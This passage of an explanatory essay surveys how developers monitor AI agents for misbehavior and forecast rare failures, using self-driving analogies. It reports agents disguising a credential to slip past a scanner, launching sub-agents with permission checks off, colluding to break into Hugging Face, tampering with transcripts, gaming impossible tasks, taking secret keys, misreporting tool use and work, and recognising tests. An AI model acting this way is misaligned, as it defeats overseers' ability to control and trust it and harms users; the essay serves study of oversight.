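*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that an agent can give several different but equally acceptable answers to one request, so a test can't simply compare its answer with a single correct one. A failure may also begin with a bad decision whose effects appear only many steps later, so people may disagree about where the agent went wrong.

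Rare events make disagreement easy to overlook. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 trajectories and each marks two as misbehavior, but they have only one of these in common. They agree on 98 of the 100. Two people who each marked two at random would agree on about 96, however. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

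Here κ is about 0.49, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A monitor that flagged exactly what the first reviewer marked would have a miss rate of 0% by her labels and 50% by her colleague's.

### Complaints and fixed rules

The simplest way to find misbehavior is to wait for users to complain or rate a response poorly, much as Waymo learns of problems from its riders. Complaints don't depend on any model's judgment, and they can reveal problems that no one was looking for. But users report only what they notice. A user who believes an agent's false claim that the tests passed may rate the agent highly.

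Sometimes misbehavior is discovered only through the damage it causes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report by the company that develops the Claude models, describes an agent that an employee had given an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered these agents, so Anthropic learned of them only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

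Developers can also write fixed rules for tool calls, the counterpart of a car's hard-braking trigger. One rule might flag any deletion outside the project folder. Another might flag a final message that mentions passing tests when the trajectory contains no test command. Such rules take little compute and are easy to understand, but an agent can delete a file in many ways, and a rule covers only the ones its writer thought of.

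An agent may also look for a way past the rule. In another case from OpenAI, an automatic scanner blocked an agent's command because it contained a login credential. The agent then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Driving software, by contrast, doesn't try to avoid setting off a car's trigger. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable.

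### Language models as monitors

A language-model monitor reads the task and the trajectory and decides whether the agent misbehaved. It is the counterpart of Waymo's Critic, and it can make two kinds of error:

miss rate = misbehavior not flagged / all misbehavior

false-alarm rate = good behavior flagged / all good behavior

Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors. Their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively little but raised moderately more false alarms. Grok-4-Fast rarely raised false alarms, while two Llama 3.1 models often did. The researchers mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, because monitoring a lot of traffic is expensive. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and might do better.

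Safety and permission violations were the easiest for the monitors to detect. When the researchers also asked the monitors to quote evidence, they missed fewer of these violations but raised many more false alarms. Asking for quotations helped little with sycophancy, and miss rates stayed high, perhaps because a hint can influence a whole chain of reasoning without any single sentence showing it.

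Training a monitor on known misbehavior worked well only for the same kind of misbehavior. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, at first missed 59% of the violations in code. After training on such violations, it missed none and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Even after training on all 153,581 examples in the researchers' collection, it missed 70% of one set of gaming cases, up from 49% before any training. A car's trigger trained only on tunnel exits in sunshine has a similar weakness.

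Half of the benchmark's examples contain misbehavior, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If one trajectory in 10,000 contained misbehavior, a monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every real case it caught. The same arithmetic applies to a car's trigger.

### Finding behavior nobody had listed

A monitor may read a trajectory and still miss the misbehavior in it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case where a coding agent had looked up the solution to its task in the project's version history. The model called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

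The tool Hodoscope helps people find misbehavior without first describing it. It compares groups of agents, on the theory that misbehavior is often more common in one group than in others. The groups might be different models working on the same tasks, or one model working under different conditions.

The software splits each trajectory into single actions, and a language model summarises each action without the details of the particular task. Searches for a function in two different projects, for example, get similar summaries. The software then converts the summaries into embeddings, like those that engineers use to search driving clips, and arranges them on a two-dimensional map with similar actions close together. At each point on the map it calculates

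difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

If 5% of one model's actions fall in a small area, compared with 1%, 0.5% and 0% for three others, the difference is 4.5 percentage points. The map shows the area in red, and a person opens a few of the actions there to see what they are.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to discover a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software projects. The flaw was that the original code was still in the version history. One red area on the map consisted of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 found the old code and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The percentages fit a test of 16 tasks, which would mean that MiniMax-M2.5 went from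 solving eight tasks to three, and the others each solved two fewer. Ordinary variation between runs could explain part of a two-task drop.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehavior:

| Test | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating | 4 | 91 |
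| SWE-bench, fixing known software faults | 3 | 29 |

The random order shows how common the misbehavior was. Even on ImpossibleBench, roughly one action in 90 was a clear case. Misbehavior that happens once in a million actions may not form a visible cluster. The comparison would also miss misbehavior that every group shares equally, just as an ensemble of driving networks can miss a mistake they all make.

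Once a person has found a new kind of misbehavior, an ordinary monitor can look for it. Adding descriptions from Hodoscope to the monitors' instructions helped weaker monitors rank a bad case above a good one more often, by up to 6.5 percentage points.

### Failures that the agent could have fixed

Developers could also ask agents to report their own failures. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested this in *Blind to What They Can Fix* with agents that write a program for a recurring task, run it, study its failures and improve it. The finished program runs without calling the model at each step. The researchers told the agents to include checks that would detect changes in what the program relied on.

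They then changed the environment, for example by delaying an observation or altering the meaning of a response from another program. They counted a failure whenever a program's score fell below half its original value. The table shows how many failures went undetected in programs written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The outcome rule is a simple alarm that goes off when the number of successes falls below half its usual level.

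| Task | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 9% |
| Adding and removing servers | 64% | 8% |
| Compiling a daily report | 89% | not available |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0% (of 8 failures) | 25% |

The comparison favors the outcome rule, because the rule's threshold is almost the same as the definition of failure. The rule also works only when the outcome is visible, and the program that compiles the daily report can't observe whether the report is correct.

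The agents could usually repair failures their programs had not reported. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in the report task. These counts include failures in some programs that had no checks.

When the researchers told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the report task. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100%. So for Codex, at least, the problem was mostly that it hadn't written checks it was able to write. These failures occurred in games and simulated services and didn't involve deception, and an agent that hides its misbehavior would be a harder case. But the missed failures resemble the car that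 passes too close to a pedestrian without braking, because nothing in the system reacts and so no one looks at the recording.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own agents

Anthropic runs two language-model monitors over its employees' use of Claude. Both work offline, reading the traffic afterwards, so they can't stop an action. ai.rud.is lists how much of each kind of traffic they read. The last column of this table adds how many times a bad request would have to occur for a monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one, assuming that Anthropic picks requests at random.

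| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by agents in common agent software | Model's output | All | 1 |
| Other reasoning that involves tools | Model's output | 5% | 59 |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
| Other traffic that involves tools | Prompt and output | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
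| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 15,000 |

The monitor in the first row has full coverage, but it reads only the output, so it may not be able to tell what the user had permitted.

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers for manual review. That number depends on the filters' settings as well as the agents' behavior, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

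The most serious incidents in the report came from traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. The UK's AI Security Institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access and some of the usual safeguards switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. If each of those ten runs had contained one incriminating request, Anthropic's monitor would have had a 2% chance of checking any of them. With 100 such requests per run, the chance would have been about 86%, so sampling is much better at catching misbehavior that spans many requests than misbehavior confined to one.

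In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For its own cybersecurity tests, it added a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the command runs, end the task and alert a person.

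Reviewers can also be the weak point. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, and during a month-long review in the spring of 2026 it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as loopholes or broken tasks. It found that people had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. The share of misbehavior that a company finally recognises is therefore a product:

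share found = share read × share the monitor flags × share reviewers confirm

If a company checks 25% of the relevant traffic, its monitor flags 80% of the bad cases in that traffic, and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the company finds 18% of all bad cases. Even a monitor that flagged every bad case in the checked traffic would raise this only to 22.5%.

OpenAI described its monitoring in July 2026, after trying out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company saw misbehavior that its pre-release tests had missed, including the GitHub post and the disguised credential, and paused access. It then built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session so the user can decide whether to continue.

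To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small number of the settings where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed cases included an agent's attempt to log in to other employees' computing environments without a good reason, and a command that would have shut down every process the agent had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. Some reviewers would probably rate these as more serious. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it didn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate.

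More figures would make such claims easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions. The most useful figures for this would be the amount of traffic read, the number of confirmed cases and the share of known cases that the monitors missed.

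### What the logs leave out

Some customers don't allow the developer to keep their data, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping even those customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models. One reason is that an attacker can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent. Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account against the customer who owned it, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing requests over time.

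Customers may have good reasons to refuse, such as a duty to protect medical records, but their absence biases the logs. If hospitals opt out, the developer may never see an agent mix up two patients' files, just as a fleet in Phoenix will never record a snowplough. The developer would then learn little about hospitals from counting misbehavior in the remaining logs.

Logs can also have gaps that the developer doesn't know about. For nearly a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors used its models with the filters for dangerous biology turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges this way. Anyone counting flags would have found none and could easily have taken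 that for good behavior. Anthropic still had the transcripts and later searched them with another model, which flagged 62 that weren't part of its authorised safety testing. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

Many consequences of an agent's actions occur after even a complete transcript ends. An agent may send an email that misleads a customer a week later, or change a database entry that another program depends on. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's effects on files, databases and outside services as well as its messages.

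### What METR found by reading the logs later

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that people can learn a lot from logs after such an event, but that doing so is difficult. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

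About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them, rather than stealing the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. A monitor reading one trajectory at a time could have flagged an agent's rule-breaking but would have missed most of the cooperation.

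The investigators first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They later received a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first, from a search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a useful test of a log search because it starts from evidence that the search didn't select.

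The logs were not fully reliable. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% the agent had altered the record of at least one tool call. All the alterations the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests. They couldn't rule out subtler ones, and their classifier had missed some cases they already knew about. A car's log can also be incomplete, but there is no reason to expect the driving software to falsify it.

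The estimates also depended on what the searches counted. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches put the figure at around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scoring.

The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents made errors that took some time to discover. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the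 attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. In this inquiry, METR was limited to questions and dates it had agreed with OpenAI, which did not cover the company's safeguards.

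### Reading a model's internal activity

METR could work out the agents' motives largely because it had their written reasoning. Future investigators may learn less from such reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers are increasingly concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

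Developers can instead monitor a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Tesla's patented trigger similarly identifies a tunnel exit from an intermediate layer of the driving network. But training such a classifier requires examples of what it should find, and developers may have few or no examples of a rare kind of misbehavior.

Anthropic has also developed a way to turn activations into text without a list of things to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information. During an audit of Claude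 Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't written this down. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods because the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions.

Lindsey writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. These monitors require access to the model. METR had the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack but couldn't run the main model involved, so it could not examine that model's activations.

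## How well do past conversations predict a new model's misbehavior?

Monitoring reveals misbehavior only after it has happened. Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on prompts that they wrote themselves or chose because earlier models had handled them badly. Such prompts can show that a model sometimes lies about its work, but not how often it will lie to ordinary users. OpenAI forecasts how often by giving the new model real conversations that people had with its predecessor. This method, called deployment simulation, resembles shadow mode in cars because the new model is tested on real situations without acting on the world.

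### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick recent conversations with the old model at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each kind of misbehavior on the list. The share it marks is the forecast.
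5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

Suppose a user asked the old model to check 40 invoices. The new model answers the same request, and the grader marks the reply if the model claims to have checked invoices it never opened. If the grader marks 250 of the new model's 100,000 replies to past requests of all kinds, the forecast is 250 per 100,000.

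Shadow mode compares the model's plan with a human driver's actions, whereas deployment simulation relies on a grader's judgment. Neither method shows what would have happened next. The user never sees the new model's reply, so we don't learn whether she would have objected or asked for something worse. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model, so, as in shadow mode, errors that build up gradually may not appear. In preliminary experiments, simulating more than one reply did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates.

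The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, people who had opted out of having their data used to improve models, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in those settings, such as when a company uploads contracts for review.

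### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, which covers only disallowed content. When the real rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts did so in 54%.

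These percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test couldn't predict a direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. The simulation still did better, but the sample is too small to establish by how much.

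The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
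| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and a developer who had seen it before release could have acted on it. The simulation also predicted that the rates of fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall sharply, but they rose.

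The researchers had registered a stricter test in advance. They asked whether the simulation would beat the simple assumption that every rate stays the same as for the previous model. Each forecast p received a score based on how improbable it made the real result, K bad replies out of N:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it failed the test (p = 0.66). The loss gives common behaviors a lot of weight, so the forecast for fabricated facts, which was off by a factor of 2.5, added more to it than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was off by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average loss, but it would not be fair to drop its worst result and keep its best.

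The simulation beat the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on behaviors chosen because they changed. Before a release, nobody knows which behaviors will change that much.

The timing also weakens the results a little. The team improved its simulation and revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures that had both made the simulation look better than it was. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers write that this should not count as a confirmed prediction.

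OpenAI has since used the method for its releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, forecast about 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Being able to check forecasts is one of the method's main attractions, so OpenAI should keep a copy of the old procedure running long enough to do so.

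### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. For example, a model asked for 17% of 2,340 might enter the calculation into the browser and present this as a search. The answer, 397.8, may be correct, but the model misrepresents how it got it. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the next section explains its cause and how OpenAI corrected it.

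OpenAI could have found calculator hacking before releasing GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release using conversations with GPT-5, their automated search for new kinds of misbehavior found it. The old conversations only needed to include the kinds of request that prompted calculator hacking, not examples of it, and nobody had to think of writing a test for it.

This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the researchers already knew about the behavior when they ran the search. The behavior was also the most common form of dishonesty or misalignment in any of the releases they studied, so a search that found it may still miss a problem a hundred times rarer.

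Three versions later, the simulation badly underestimated the same behavior. To find out why, Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. They first had GPT-5.4 respond again to real conversations people had had with it. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the new replies and the original ones had to come from the simulation. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old conversations with those in new ones to measure how much the change in conversations mattered.

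Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that ran the model differently than ChatGPT does, and they say they have since fixed it. In the tests for GPT-5.6, the typical simulation error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, produced no calculator hacking.

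### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and OpenAI writes that it has already affected the results of alignment tests. Driving networks don't have this problem, since they have no reason to brake more carefully during a test.

Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often recognised the tests by obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in "solution.py". In two sets of alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned how it would be graded or monitored in 62% and 76% of cases,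 compared with 0.12% in real use.

In that comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. A newer model has to continue a conversation that another model began, often with simulated tools, which may give it more clues that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models.

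Astra still looked better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. This check is useful, but it catches only awareness that a model writes down. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so it may also reveal less about whether the model has recognised a test.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model uses tools, because the result of each tool call depends on the state of the world outside the conversation. Suppose a coding agent originally fixed a failing test by editing one file, but the new model first deletes a folder of temporary files and then lists the remaining files. The recording doesn't contain that list, and the correct result depends on which files existed that day. Every later result also has to reflect the deletion.

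Recreating all of this is often impossible because colleagues will have changed the code and databases many times since. Giving the new model access to the live systems would be worse, because if it misbehaved during the test, it could delete real data or leak real passwords.

OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools. The simulator can consult the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past tool calls and their results. It can also run commands in the copy and look things up in outside services without changing them. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex.

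To measure realism, they showed a language-model judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A score near 50% can also mean that the judge isn't very good. In the later tests, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time with its own replies and 42.6% with Astra's, so it could tell the two apart slightly better than chance. The score also measures whether a result looks plausible, not whether it is correct. If a real system would have let the agent delete a customer's data but the simulator replies "permission denied", the run may look realistic, and the deletion will be missing from the forecast. The original record helps least when the new model does something its predecessor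 didn't, which is when new misbehavior is most likely.

The best evidence that the method works for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that the model would take severe actions (ones a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to) more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees began using the model, internal monitoring found an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed records came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier.

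A forecast based on randomly sampled conversations is representative only of the kind of use they were sampled from. So a simulation based on employees' coding sessions could hardly have predicted GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation.

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 runs of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. Although Astra was flagged less often overall, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

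### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of appearing in a sample of one million. If it appeared once, the forecast would be one in a million, which is ten times too high. If it didn't appear, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the rate was probably below three in a million.

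Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement. The developer divides conversations into groups, samples more heavily from the riskier ones, and then corrects for the uneven sampling:

overall rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Here W is a group's share of all conversations and r is the failure rate within it. Say 1% of conversations involve deleting data, and the model deletes the wrong database in one of every 100,000 of those and never in any others. That is one failure in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 10,000 deletion requests and probably no failures. A sample of a million deletion requests would contain about ten failures, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1% gives the correct overall rate. Driving engineers need the same correction after oversampling rare scenes. But this works only if the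 developer has guessed where the failures are, and a failure in an apparently harmless group will still go unnoticed.

Importance sampling makes the failure itself more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model, collect its replies to one request, and give each reply a weight that corrects for the change:

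estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

For each of the k replies xᵢ, h is 1 if a grader judges it harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write it, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so in 20%. About 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version will be harmful. If each of those is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model, it gets a weight of 0.0005, and the original model's estimated rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

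The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the original model's harmful replies are of a kind the unsafe version writes only once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight will be 5 and the estimate will be about 100 times too high.

To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues keep the unsafe version close to the original. They compute the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and safe examples and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. They can also blend the two versions' word probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few words. A search then picks the settings expected to give the most reliable estimates. On requests for harmful help, and on tests of flattery and made-up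 facts, the method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

The experiments also showed how misleading a single reply can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. With 10,000 replies per request, the grader judged at least one reply harmful for 74% of the requests. Some of those judgments may be wrong. A grader that flagged just one in 10,000 harmless replies would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved.

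The estimate for one request may not hold for a rewording with the same meaning. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A developer therefore needs estimates for many versions of a request.

The method also requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models giving single replies without written reasoning. An agent may take hundreds of steps to misbehave, and the weight p/q is a product over all of them, so it can vary enormously from one run to the next.

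### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer can also try to predict failures that haven't appeared in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given request will produce the unwanted behavior. A request may get a safe answer every time in testing but still have a 0.1% chance of a harmful one. Among more requests, the riskiest will usually be worse, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular pattern. If p is the probability for the riskiest request among n, then

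−ln(−ln p) ≈ a + b ln n

where a and b are constants. They estimate these from the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend the line.

Under the formula, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Each further tenfold increase cuts it by another quarter, so the chance is 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000.

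In the main experiments, researchers asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but with a forecast of 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

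To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can express the same instructions in many ways. Importance sampling can estimate the probability of any harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues used it to predict the riskiest requests in a held-out set. Both studies assume that future requests will resemble those in the test. But people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the old ones fail, and a new tool can allow failures that no earlier request could have caused.

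### Turning records into tests

Once a developer knows about a rare failure, they need many examples of it to test a fix. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds such examples in records of agents at work. The system does for these records roughly what Mobileye's Meteor does for driving clips, except that a person describes the failure to TraceDance.

A developer might ask for cases in which an agent restarted a failed job without reading the error log. A language model writes a short program that looks for a failed job followed by the same command, without the log being opened in between. The program scans all the records using little compute, and a small language model reads only the matches to confirm them. On average, a request involved 128,297 record scans and produced 706 candidates and 40 finished test cases.

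The system then cuts each record just before the bad decision. In this example, the new model is given the record of the failed job but not the restart, and writes the next step. Three language models grade that step from 0 to 5 against a description of good and bad responses, and the step passes if its average is 4 or more. The test doesn't require simulated tools because it ends before the step takes effect.

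The system built 107 tests, with a total of 4,125 cases, from 252,557 sessions with two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. When people checked 100 of the cases, both reviewers agreed in 84 that the original agent had done what the request described. Some of the other 16 would therefore test a model on a mistake the original agent didn't make.

Nine leading models passed only 26.7% of the cases on average. Of the failed responses, 38% showed the bad behavior, which is about 28% of all responses. In another 57% of the failures, the model avoided the behavior but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass. We can't estimate from these rates how often agents misbehave in use, because every case comes from a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong. OpenAI's challenging prompts have the same bias.

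Grading a single step can also be unfair, because some agents that fail might have made the necessary check one step later. When a job had failed, the average pass rate was 0.6% because the models rarely read the log in their next step. Across all the tests, responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same cases. To find out whether an agent would have made the check later, a developer would have to let it continue, which again requires realistic tools.

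## What happens when misbehavior found by monitors is trained away?

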